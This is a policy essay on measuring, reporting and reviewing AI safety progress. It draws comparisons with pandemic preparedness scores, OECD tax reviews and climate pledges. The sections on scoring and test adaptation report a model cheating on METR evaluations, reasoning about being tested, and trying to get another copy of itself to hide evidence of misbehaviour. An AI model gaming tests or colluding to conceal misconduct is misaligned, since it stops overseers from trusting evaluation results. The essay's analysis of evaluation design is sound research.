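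*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) finds that in every joint test the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Several others ran their own tests or variations, but most of the evidence comes from different graders judging the same outputs, so it is less informative about what would happen if ten laboratories each ran the whole test themselves. More members shared the work in the cybersecurity strand, which Britain led. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) describes the EU's AI Office as one of three members that ran the strand's evaluations.

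Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent test, including some on phishing and impersonation. Four institutes helped design the test without leading it, and only Kenya's didn't run any models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* also reports that the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A target that relied on automatic grading would therefore be weakest for speakers of languages the test was meant to include. Human grading in those languages would reduce the problem but cost more.

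### How the rules change the score

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, but detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

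| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 30 hours. It solves three without cheating, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if evaluators exclude the tasks where it cheated, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the model's success rate is 50%, so it is shorter than 30 hours under the first rule and longer under the other two. Excluding tasks also removes data. METR lost several of its most informative long tasks this way, and the upper end of the resulting interval for the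 time horizon is more than five years of full-time work.

Counting cheating as failure could make a dangerous model look safe. If a target required extra safeguards above a horizon of 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the limit with a horizon of 11.3 hours, partly because the tasks it cheated on counted as failures, even though it might have been able to solve them without cheating. Its developer would have no reason to dispute the result. Counting cheating as success avoids this problem but gives finding a bug in the test the same credit as days of software work.

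METR published all three estimates and called none of them robust. It instead used other benchmark scores, provided by OpenAI, and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. A target based on time horizons would need a similar fallback. The target could specify in advance how to score cheating, require developers to publish the cheating rate beside the score, and declare the measurement invalid if the choice of scoring rule changed the result too much.

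The harness used to run a test can affect the result as much as the scoring method does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that a model has to work out without instructions. It tests capability rather than safety, but tests of dangerous capabilities also depend on harnesses. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, where it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. It scored up to 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

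Reasoning effort explains little of the gap. With it set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best Standard result. Astra also cost less to run in the Provider Adapter. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the effect of retaining reasoning and condensing conversations for GPT-5.6 Sol.

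Many news reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, the Standard one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet had made this comparison itself. Astra scored about eight times as high as its predecessor when both used the same harness, but comparing scores from different harnesses made it seem thirteen times as high.

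ARC Prize defends using both harnesses because they measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Its solution is to publish both scores with clear labels. For a safety target, the choice of harness depends on the purpose. Evaluators looking for dangerous capabilities should use the strongest harness they can build, since an attacker might do the same. Reviewers comparing companies need a harness that is equally fair to all of them, though it may underestimate every model.

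The Network has begun to standardise such choices. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents the Network's first guidance on how evaluators should choose benchmarks, draw out capabilities, keep logs and make results comparable. The guidance treats a model's settings and the scoring criteria as separate threats to comparability. In the Paris Declaration, published on Government.nl, the signatories recognise that the Network can help make methods and results more comparable across regions. This would also make their planned repository of findings more useful.

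### When models and developers adapt to the test

A standard test may stop working if the model can recognise it. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment and showing "substantial situational awareness". A model that can detect a test could behave well during it and differently afterwards, and this would count as an improvement under a target for harmful tendencies.

Because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, METR thinks OpenAI would probably also notice more serious tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. This is plausible, since OpenAI's own incident reports included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

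The difficulty with this interpretation is that both good and bad behaviour could then count as grounds for concern. METR responds by looking at how the developer achieved the improvement. It approves of OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its chain of thought, the written reasoning the model produces before acting. If developers punished bad intentions in that text, the model might learn to leave them out and still act on them. METR also values monitoring of models inside the company, and says that outsiders need deep access to internal systems to tell good behaviour from well-hidden bad behaviour. An ordinary test before release cannot make that distinction. A regime could set process targets, such as a promise not to train against the chain of thought, alongside any target for a lower rate of misbehaviour.

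Developers can adapt to tests too. Most tasks in the agent test came from public datasets, which any developer could use for training. A model trained on those questions, or on close imitations, would score better without necessarily becoming safer elsewhere. Keeping some questions secret helps, because a model that does much better on public questions than on comparable secret ones has probably learned the test. AISI reports that Canada's institute favours openness about aims and methods but would withhold sensitive datasets, partly to keep them out of training data. But outsiders can't check a secret test for mistakes. A regime could reduce this problem by letting several institutes see the questions and by retiring and publishing some each year.

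A safety score can also rise because the model has become more competent. In the agent test, some harmless tasks left out important details or contained a hidden danger. The agent failed these tasks if it refused, did something harmful, or couldn't operate its tools.

| Result | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 60 | 80 |
| Failed to operate the tools | 30 | 0 |
| Did something harmful | 10 | 20 |

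The pass rate rises from 60% to 80%, but the stronger model does harm twice as often. Developers improve competence anyway, so they could meet a target based on this pass rate without doing any safety work. Seah and colleagues guard against such mistakes by having graders record the type of failure and by separately scoring whether the agent's output was comprehensible and its reasoning consistent with its actions. A target could count only the harmful failures. Reviewers could also compare each model with others of similar ability to see whether ability fully explains its safety score.

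### What COVID-19 revealed about preparedness scores

Governments had scored their readiness for epidemics for several years before COVID-19 showed how well the scores predicted results. The Joint External Evaluation (JEE) and the Global Health Security (GHS) Index attracted most of the attention. The JEE is a voluntary World Health Organization (WHO) assessment of 19 areas, such as laboratories and disease surveillance. The GHS Index rates 195 countries from 0 to 100. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produced it with the Economist Intelligence Unit.

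In the first results, countries with higher scores tended to report more COVID-19 deaths. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared both scores with deaths per million people up to July 2020. The correlation, which can range from −1 to 1, was 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the JEE. The United States had the highest index score in the world. Once Haider and colleagues accounted for the share of people over 65, neither score had a significant link with deaths. The scores also did little to explain how quickly countries found their first case, which depended mostly on how many infected travellers were likely to arrive from China.

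These comparisons had two serious flaws. COVID-19 killed far more old people than young ones, and rich countries with high scores tend to have older populations. Those countries also report their deaths more completely. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) estimates that high-income countries reported about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths and sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. At those rates, a rich country with 1,000 deaths would report 750 and a poor one with 2,000 would report 180.

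Researchers can avoid some of this bias by using excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number a country would normally expect, because counting them doesn't depend on diagnosing the virus. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, used estimates of excess deaths for 183 countries. They divided each country's estimate by the number of people who would have died there if every age group had died at the American rate. A country with 30,000 excess deaths and 20,000 expected deaths would score 1.5. The correlation with the GHS Index was 0.11 before this age adjustment and −0.39 after it, which means that countries rated as better prepared tended to do better.

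The 2024 study had a similar result for the months before vaccines. After correcting for incomplete reporting, Ledesma and colleagues found that a 10% higher index score was associated with 13.5% fewer infections in the first 100 days and, after also adjusting for age, 15.7% fewer deaths. Both associations were weaker after 300 days.

The reanalyses do not fully validate the index. The 2023 result disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues used estimates of excess deaths from the WHO or The Economist, which they say rely more heavily on reported deaths. Their main analysis also used the 2021 edition of the index, which came out during the pandemic. According to the GHS Index website, which promotes the study, some of the researchers came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index. This connection doesn't make the study wrong, but independent confirmation would be stronger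 evidence.

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, also corrected for age, under-reporting and many other factors, and still found no meaningful link. They studied 177 countries and measured infections and the share of infected people who died, rather than excess deaths. Infections were lower where people trusted their government and one another. Earlier studies may also have measured outcomes too soon. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the correlation between index scores and death rates in the larger EU countries and Britain was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021.

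The index may also measure wealth and good government more than preparation for epidemics. In the 2023 study, excess deaths correlated at −0.60 with government effectiveness, but only −0.12 with whether a country practised its emergency plans. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared 59 countries and found that those with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But the link was weaker when advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately, and in most years it was not statistically significant in either group. Splitting a small sample makes a real effect harder to detect, so preparation may still have helped. Even so, a government could not assume that raising its score would save lives.

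AI safety scores could fail in similar ways. General capability can raise a safety score just as national wealth seems to raise a preparedness score, and comparing models of similar capability is like comparing countries at a similar level of development. Incident reports have the same bias as reported deaths, because a developer that monitors its models closely will find more to report. AI has no direct equivalent of excess deaths, but outside assessors could inspect a random sample of a model's activity and estimate what share of incidents the developer had missed.

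A score can also predict familiar problems but not unusual ones. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* examined 96 countries' scores on the Joint External Evaluation, which rates preparedness for health emergencies. It found that the scores had limited value for predicting COVID-19 outcomes, although higher scores were associated with lower mortality from other infectious diseases. Similarly, a test that predicts everyday AI fraud might be of little use for predicting a rare catastrophe.

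The JEE gives each government a baseline for measuring its own progress. Haider and colleagues add that the WHO never designed it to compare countries, but politicians turned it into a ranking. People could misuse an AI safety score in the same way, particularly if developers had tested their models in different harnesses.

Health researchers had data from more than 170 countries and millions of deaths, and they still disagree about whether the scores predicted anything. A regime for frontier AI might cover only a dozen developers, too few for this kind of statistical test. Evaluators could avoid waiting for a catastrophe by starting with smaller, more frequent failures. For example, they could check whether the models that cheat most in tests also cheat most in ordinary use.

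## Reporting progress

Developers would need to publish figures on cheating in tests and in ordinary use, in a form outsiders can compare, before evaluators could find out whether the same models cheat most in both. The reports developers file under the OECD's HAIP framework have so far contained few figures of any kind.

### What makes reports comparable

Readers of Norland's brewery reports could compare its water use from year to year, or with a neighbour's, because every country used the same unit and counted the same things. A safety report needs similar detail, so its writers should say which models and dates it covers, define their terms and give the totals behind any percentage. They should separate what the organisation already does from what it plans to do. If they change how they calculate a figure, they should recalculate earlier years, or readers may mistake the change in method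 for progress.

The questions largely determine whether a report contains these details. Suppose an international body asks two developers about outside testing in three different ways.

| Question | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| How do you use outside testers? | "We work with leading experts throughout development." | "Specialists examine our systems as appropriate." |
| Did outsiders test every frontier model you released this year? | Yes | No |
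| How many of the frontier models you released this year did outsiders test? | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Nobody could rank the developers by their answers to the open question. Readers could tell from the yes-or-no answers that the developers differ, but they would need the numbers to see by how much. If outsiders tested only one of Developer B's five models the following year, the developer's share would fall from 75% to 20%, but its yes-or-no answer would still be "no".

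Fixed questions suit a narrower range of participants, though. A bank that runs a customer chatbot on another company's model releases no frontier models, so it would have to answer "no" or "0 of 0". Answering "no" would make the bank look careless, and "0 of 0" would give no information about its chatbot. With an open question, the bank could explain how it tests the chatbot before customers use it. An international body therefore has to weigh flexibility, which lets varied organisations take part, against comparability.

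### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) in May 2023 under Japan's presidency. That December its ministers adopted policies that included a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings study, describes the code and how reporting on it developed. The code encourages developers to take 11 actions, including identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly, authenticating content and developing technical standards. In March 2024 the G7 committed to finding ways to monitor how developers applied it. The OECD drew up a questionnaire, tested it that summer with feedback from industry, academia and civil society, and launched it on 7 February 2025.

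The first version of the OECD's reporting framework had 39 questions, most of them open-ended, in seven sections, with no page limit. Organisations could take part if they were based in an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI, or a jurisdiction that had adopted the OECD's AI principles. The OECD had published 19 reports by the start of May 2025. Bogen and colleagues counted 24 by late November, and the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gives 25 for the first round.

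The HAIP Friends Group, made up of governments that support the process, has grown to 57 countries and one region, more than twice the number of reports organisations submitted in the first year. In *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, the French trade publication Alliancy called the result modest for a G7 initiative.

The participants were varied. Nine of the first 24 came from Japan and seven from the United States, but none came from Britain, France or Italy, which are also in the G7. Eighteen had at least 250 employees and three had fewer than ten. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists Fayston Preparatory School, in South Korea, alongside Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

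### What the first reports contained

Bogen and colleagues read all 24 reports and interviewed people who had helped design the framework, civil society representatives, and staff at major developers and deployers. Their survey drew 110 responses, with researchers the largest group. About half the respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. Respondents chose whether to answer, so awareness among AI professionals generally could be lower.

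The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Bogen and colleagues list Microsoft's at 60 pages, OpenAI's at 30, Google's at 28 and Anthropic's at 10. Length is a poor measure of how much each company disclosed, because about a third of participants relied heavily on links to other documents. Some developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build, gave short, uniform answers that referred readers to those documents. If a company later edits or deletes a linked page, readers will struggle to tell what it reported in 2025.

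Participants also differed in what they reported. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details about particular models, and one focused on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, while the rest mixed the two or took another approach. A reader comparing tests of two models might therefore find a test in one report and a company policy in the other. TELUS Digital, a Canadian firm, marked several sections as not applicable because it did not deploy advanced AI systems. Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy, described how it advises its clients.

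Even detailed answers were mostly general and hard to verify. Many questions covered whether an organisation did something but not how, so companies confirmed they had privacy policies and revealed little about them. Most companies did not clearly separate existing practices from planned ones. They described red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results. Bogen and colleagues attribute this partly to the framework's design, because the OECD wanted to document and compare approaches rather than judge whether they worked.

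An industry contributor to the OECD's AI blog is more positive, and says companies already provide "comparable, repeatable disclosures" that governments can add up and build on. The article likens them to the standardised risk disclosures of large banks. But banks calculate many of their disclosures under common rules, and the first HAIP reports had hardly any numbers to compare. The reports were repeatable in that a company could answer the same questions a year later.

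Open questions have not clearly made participation easier, which weakens the case for them. Some people told Bogen and colleagues that such questions could put companies off, because staff had to spend time deciding what to include and how to present it. Small firms in particular may lack the people and policy knowledge for that. Companies with strong safety practices also gain less from taking part if readers cannot see that their practices are stronger. A shorter form with clearer questions could therefore attract more participants and produce more comparable answers, although companies with weak practices have a reason to resist closer comparison and may stop taking part if it embarrasses them.

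### The argument over scoring

University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants. The OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a blog post about their findings, reports that companies were writing for regulators, business customers, job-seeking students and their own employees. Many found the internal work as valuable as publication, because departments had to agree on terms and work out who was responsible for what. Companies can get these benefits even if outsiders can't compare the reports, which may help explain why companies tolerated such loose questions.

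The researchers also presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, attended by companies and other interested groups. Several participants strongly objected, fearing that simple rankings would distort incentives, discourage organisations from taking part, and turn reports into attempts to look good. The blog post agrees and argues that a report should earn recognition for openness and that any evaluation should be qualitative.

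Experience with epidemic preparedness scores partly supports the objectors, because politicians turned assessments meant for national use into a ranking. A score based on the first HAIP reports would also have rewarded good writing, because nobody had checked the answers. But outsiders can score public documents without the companies' consent, as Stelling and colleagues did with the twelve frontier safety frameworks, and vague reports give them worse evidence. The OECD could publish comparable answers to each question without combining them into a single score, so that a customer worried about security could look at those answers alone.

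### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised reporting framework on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. According to the OECD (2026), organisations from seven countries had piloted it. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with space for a written explanation, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how each describes it. Model developers, application developers and deployers each get questions suited to their role. For example, a bank that deploys a chatbot no longer has to answer questions meant for model developers, and readers can compare its answers with those of other deployers.

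The OECD also simplified the form to attract small and medium-sized firms, and added questions on AI agents. Companies that operate in the European Union may find the form less work than it looks, because they can reuse evidence they prepared for EU regulators. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (2026), CeSIA found that 80% of the questions concern requirements that the EU's AI Act and its code of practice also cover, and that 58% of those, or just under half of all the questions, align strongly or partly. HAIP answers are public, however, so the framework may change what outsiders can see more than what these companies do.

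The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires participants to answer every question, report at least once every 12 months and attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but not whether the answers are true. The OECD may remove an organisation from its public list for giving inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with its report, but someone would first have to discover the problem.

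At the launch, the OECD named 55 organisations that had pledged to report under the new version. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (November 2026), 31 organisations reported between June and September. At least 24 of the 55 had therefore not reported by the end of September, and more if some of the 31 had never pledged. Even so, the OECD received more reports in those four months than in all of 2025.

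The pledges came from a different mix of organisations than the first reports. Many of the new organisations are French, including Capgemini, Criteo and RATP, which runs much of the Paris transport network. France held the G7 presidency that year. Japan, which started the process, had supplied the most participants in 2025. This suggests organisations join when their government promotes the scheme. Of the 24 organisations in the Brookings study, ten did not appear on the pledge list under the same name.

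| Developer | HAIP report by November 2025 | Pledged to use version 2.0 | Signed the Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | No | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | No | No |

Only Microsoft and OpenAI did all three. A developer could report under version 2.0 without having pledged to, so the table does not rule out reports from Anthropic or Google.

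The OECD originally asked for reports by 1 September 2026 for its next analytical review. In November it gave 15 January 2027 as the cut-off for a forthcoming analytical report, so organisations that missed the earlier date have another chance to submit.

### Counting practices and measuring results

The new format has already produced some usable counts. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (December 2026) reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents. Of those 26, 20 (77%) report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 describe how they manage those risks over a system's lifetime. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and memory available to the model. Whole-system assessment matters because a model with access to a company's payment system can do damage that the same model could not do in a chat window.

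These counts are based on what organisations reported about themselves. An organisation that assesses whole systems but did not say so would be missing from the eight, and one that exaggerated its practices might be included. The 31 organisations also volunteered, so the 77% does not describe the industry as a whole.

Changes in who reports can also distort the trend. Suppose ten more organisations that use agents join next year and three of them report specific practices for identifying the risks. The share falls from 77% to 64%, even if every existing participant keeps its practices. If instead the six organisations without such practices stop reporting, the share rises to 100% without any organisation improving. The OECD is trying to attract smaller firms, so its mix of participants may well change. It could avoid this problem by also publishing results for only those organisations that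 reported in both years.

The new questions make comparison with 2025 difficult. The OECD has kept the seven sections, but their headings are too broad to serve as measures. The earliest sound comparison of tick-box answers would be between 2026 and 2027, if the OECD keeps the wording the same.

A count of organisations also shows how common a practice is, but not how well it works. Bogen and colleagues recommended adding quantitative measurements, but the OECD's launch announcement lists none among the main changes in version 2.0. Most of the seven sections could easily include numerical questions, as these invented examples show.

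| Section | A figure that organisations could report every year |
|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | Share of new models that outsiders tested before release |
| Risk management and information security | Median days taken to fix a reported vulnerability |
| Transparency reporting | Share of released models with published limitations |
| Organisational governance and incident management | Median days from detecting a serious incident to disclosing it |
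| Content authentication and provenance | Share of generated images that carry a detectable mark |
| Research and investment | Share of research spending that goes to safety |
| Advancing human and global interests | No obvious single figure |

Some of these figures would apply only to model developers, which is less of a problem now that the OECD asks different questions of organisations in different roles. Each figure would need a definition, since companies might otherwise disagree about whether a minor software update counts as a new model. Unlike an incident count, time to disclosure does not automatically make a developer look worse for detecting more incidents. A developer that took 40 days one year and 15 the next would have made progress that outsiders could see, provided it had not narrowed its definition of a serious incident.

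### The repository promised in Paris

HAIP reports mostly describe how organisations manage risk, whereas the public repository that the Paris signatories promised would hold evaluation findings. According to the text on Government.nl, these findings "could encompass" red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. The signatories do not name a host, format or opening date. As far as news reports show, nobody has built the repository yet.

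The format will largely determine whether the repository is useful. For each result, readers would need the exact model version, the date, the harness, the number of attempts and the rule for scoring cheating. Without the harness, for example, GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores would look like a contradiction or a sudden improvement. Mandatory fields would work better than the open questions of the first HAIP reports, because every entry would concern a model that someone had tested. Evaluators could still explain anything unusual in writing.

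The promise covers only "non-sensitive" findings, so developers could withhold results that are merely embarrassing as well as those that are dangerous to publish, such as a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon. The repository could show these gaps by listing every frontier model that a signatory releases and leaving the entry blank where nobody has published findings.

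Google and Meta did not sign, but their models might still appear in the reporting, because governments and researchers also promised to publish findings from their own evaluations. Britain's AI Security Institute, for instance, tests models from several developers. Readers would then need to know who ran each test as well as who made the model.

A separate project, the Global AI Progress Hub, is further along in that it has an opening date: the public should get access in spring 2027. Partnership on AI, a non-profit with more than 150 partner organisations, announced the hub in July 2026. Organisations can use it to document their actions and the effects, and an independent annual report will assess the data. The hub will first track actions that come out of international summits, which could include the Paris promises, but its organisers have not presented it as a repository for evaluation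 findings.

The Paris signatories may be able to build on existing work. The OECD already collects and publishes company reports, and the international testing network has begun writing guidance on comparable tests. The G7 planned to include both in discussions under France's 2026 presidency. The network could define the fields for reporting a model's test results, and the OECD could publish those results beside the developer's HAIP report. Readers could then compare what a company claims to do about a risk with how its latest model performed in tests for that risk.

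## Reviewing progress

A customer who compares a developer's HAIP report with its test results is doing a rough review. A formal review has rules, set in advance, for who sees the evidence, who writes the finding and who can block it. These rules can differ a lot between procedures with the same name.

### Four kinds of review

In a self-assessment, the participant examines itself, as in the HAIP framework. In an expert review, specialists who do not represent any participant carry out the assessment. In a peer review, participants examine each other, and a secretariat usually drafts the report. Outsiders can also score participants from public documents without their cooperation, as Stelling and colleagues did with the frontier safety frameworks.

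| Type | Who sees the evidence | Who writes the finding | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The participant | The participant | The participant, by leaving things out |
| Expert review | Specialists, within agreed limits | The specialists | Often nobody, though the participant can refuse access or ask for redactions |
| Peer review | Other participants and the secretariat | Usually the secretariat, for the peers to approve | The peers, and sometimes the participant |
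| Scoring by outsiders | Anyone, but only public documents | The scorers | Nobody, though the participant can publish less |

Reviewers need a participant's cooperation to see confidential evidence, and participants usually want some control over the findings in return. Outside scorers can publish whatever they like but have less evidence. In the brewery example, the visiting reviewers saw that Norland's rinse-water plant was half built. A self-assessment might have called it "under construction", and an outsider with just the action plan would have known only its due date.

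Peer reviewers know the subject and face the same problems at home, so they are hard to mislead. They also have a reason to be lenient, because the officials they criticise this year may review them next year.

### The OECD's annual tax review

Multinational companies can cut their tax bills by booking profits in low-tax countries, a practice tax officials call base erosion and profit shifting (BEPS). To make this easier to spot, members of a framework run by the OECD and the G20 have committed to a minimum standard called country-by-country reporting. A corporate group with annual revenue of at least €750 million must report its revenue, profit, tax, employees and assets for each country where it operates. It files the report with its home tax authority, which passes it to the authorities in the other countries.

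The members also agreed to annual reviews of their work on the standard. The OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting* (2026) presents the ninth review, which covers 142 countries and territories. The previous round covered the same number, according to the OECD's *Progress continues in strengthening tax transparency through country by country reporting* (2025). The reviewers examine each country's laws, its arrangements for exchanging the reports, and whether it keeps them confidential and uses them properly. They do not examine whether companies shift less profit, so this is a review of a process target.

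The OECD's *BEPS Action 13 on Country-by-Country Reporting* (2020) sets out the procedure:

1. The country answers a questionnaire about its laws and procedures. The OECD secretariat checks it for missing answers and obvious mistakes.
2. Other members can read the questionnaire on a secure site and comment on their own dealings with the country.
3. The secretariat shows these comments only to the country under review, which may reply.
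4. The secretariat drafts a short section on the country, with any recommendations. The country can ask for changes, and silence counts as approval.
5. A working group of tax officials receives the draft in up to two written rounds. Silence again counts as approval.
6. If the group has still not approved the section, it discusses it at a meeting, where the country can put its case.
7. The group sends the full report to all members of the framework, who adopt it and decide whether to make it public.

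A country under review can therefore contest its section several times and attach a response, but the procedure gives it no explicit veto. The meeting is also the country's last chance to show that it has fixed a problem before the report comes out, so officials have a reason to hurry a regulation through.

The rule on silence makes it feasible to review 142 countries a year because the group only has to discuss contested cases. The questionnaire also saves work, since many questions need only a yes or no and a reference to the relevant law, and a country that took part the year before mostly reports what has changed. A country can skip a year if no company based there is large enough to report and the country doesn't want other countries' reports. This avoids a problem with the first HAIP questionnaire, which included many questions that did not apply to some organisations.

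The questionnaires, peers' comments and drafts are confidential to the participants, so the public can read a recommendation but can't find out which government complained. Companies and civil society groups may send in information but have no formal part in the evaluation. The accounting firm EY (2025) explains that the working group relies on another international body's assessments of confidentiality, which are also not public. EY also reports that in the 2025 round, 89 countries and territories had given enough detail to assure the reviewers that they used the reports properly.

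The OECD gives no ratings, but governments can still treat the absence of criticism as a good rating. Azerbaijan's tax service announced that the 2026 review had confirmed the country's "full compliance" and made no recommendations, according to the news agency Report (2026). Governments presumably want to make such announcements and avoid having to explain a bad result, which probably gives the review some of its influence.

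Governments could use much of this procedure to review the promises they made in the Paris Declaration on AI. Peers could check every year whether each signatory government has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and whether its law protects those who use it. The method would work less well for assessing the safety of a particular model, because peers can read another country's tax law but would need a laboratory and the developer's permission to test a model before release.

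### The Paris Agreement's pledges

The Paris Agreement on climate change, adopted in 2015, is a binding treaty under which countries choose their own pledges. Each country must submit a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and take measures aimed at achieving it, but it isn't obliged to succeed. Each new pledge is supposed to go further than the last.

Countries make new pledges every five years. Two years before each round, governments assess their collective progress in a global stocktake. The first ended in 2023 and the next is due in 2028. Countries also report on their own progress every two years, and technical experts check these reports.

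The treaty's rules do not allow the expert teams to judge whether a country's pledge is adequate, and the stocktake assesses countries only as a group. Governments can therefore find that the pledges fall far short in total, but the process produces no official finding that any individual country's pledge is too small.

Countries were slow to submit their latest round of pledges. They had agreed to submit them 9 to 12 months before the relevant annual meeting, according to the UNFCCC's *Message to parties and observers NDC synthesis report update*, a notice from the treaty's secretariat. This put the deadline in February 2025. By the end of September 2025, 64 countries had submitted pledges. The number had reached 163 by 9 November 2026, according to a draft text from COP31, the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026).

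The secretariat's latest estimate, published in October 2026, is based on pledges from 154 parties that produce about 70% of the world's emissions. If they all keep their pledges, global emissions in 2035 will be 6% below the 2019 level, or 9% below if poorer countries also meet targets that depend on outside help. The Straits Times' *World’s climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what’s needed* (2026) compares this with the cuts scientists consider necessary, which are about 60% to limit warming to 1.5°C and 37% to stay below 2°C.

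| Estimate published | Pledges from | Cut by 2035, without conditional targets | Cut by 2035, with conditional targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 113 countries | 10% | 14% |
| October 2026 | 154 parties | 6% | 9% |

The 2025 figures come from allAfrica's *Global Emissions Could Fall 12 Percent By 2035 Under Current Climate Pledges* (2025), whose headline number is the midpoint of the two. More countries have pledged since then, yet the expected cut has shrunk. According to The Straits Times, this is because the United States has left the agreement and because the secretariat previously had to guess what many missing pledges would contain. The smaller expected cut shows how much one large participant can matter to a regime that depends on voluntary effort, even one based on a treaty. It doesn't mean that the remaining countries weakened their promises.

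The five-year cycle has not clearly made countries more ambitious. WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026) notes that, according to the secretariat's reports, 90% of parties say the first stocktake informed their new pledges. But a government can say this about a pledge it would have made anyway. The IEA's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* (2026) finds that the new pledges imply no faster yearly cuts than the previous ones. The UN Environment Programme uses a different method and is slightly more positive. Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* reports its conclusion that countries' plans would deliver at most a third of the cuts needed by 2035.

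Defenders of the Paris Agreement compare current warming projections with those made before 2015. Some of the earlier projections exceeded 4°C, whereas the COP31 draft gives about 2.6°C if countries fully carry out their plans. But solar panels and batteries also became far cheaper in those years, and nobody can say with confidence how much of the improvement the pledges caused.

Warming would be even lower, at 1.7 to 2.3°C, if countries also met their long-term targets, most of which are for net zero around 2050, according to Business Standard's *Current climate pledges will cut emissions by just 6% by 2035* (2026). But like ICAO's 2050 goal, these targets fall due long after today's governments will have left office.

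### What a review does to pledges

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested pledge and review with a laboratory game, described in *An Experimental Investigation into "Pledge and Review" in Climate Negotiations*. Volunteers played in small groups. Each player had some money and could pay part of it into a common effort to prevent a loss to the whole group. Everyone gained when someone paid, but each player did better individually by letting the others pay.

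Each group first chose a collective target. Each player pledged an amount and then decided how much to pay, with no obligation to keep the pledge. Some groups had no review. In the others, players also assessed one another, and the only penalty for a bad assessment was embarrassment.

The groups with a review set higher targets and pledged more, but their contributions hardly differed from those of the other groups. In an invented example, players without a review pledge 6 units and contribute 5, while players with a review pledge 8 and also contribute 5. The review leaves contributions unchanged and lowers the share of the pledged amount that players contribute from 83% to 63%. Anyone who looked only at the pledges would wrongly conclude that the review had raised effort by a third.

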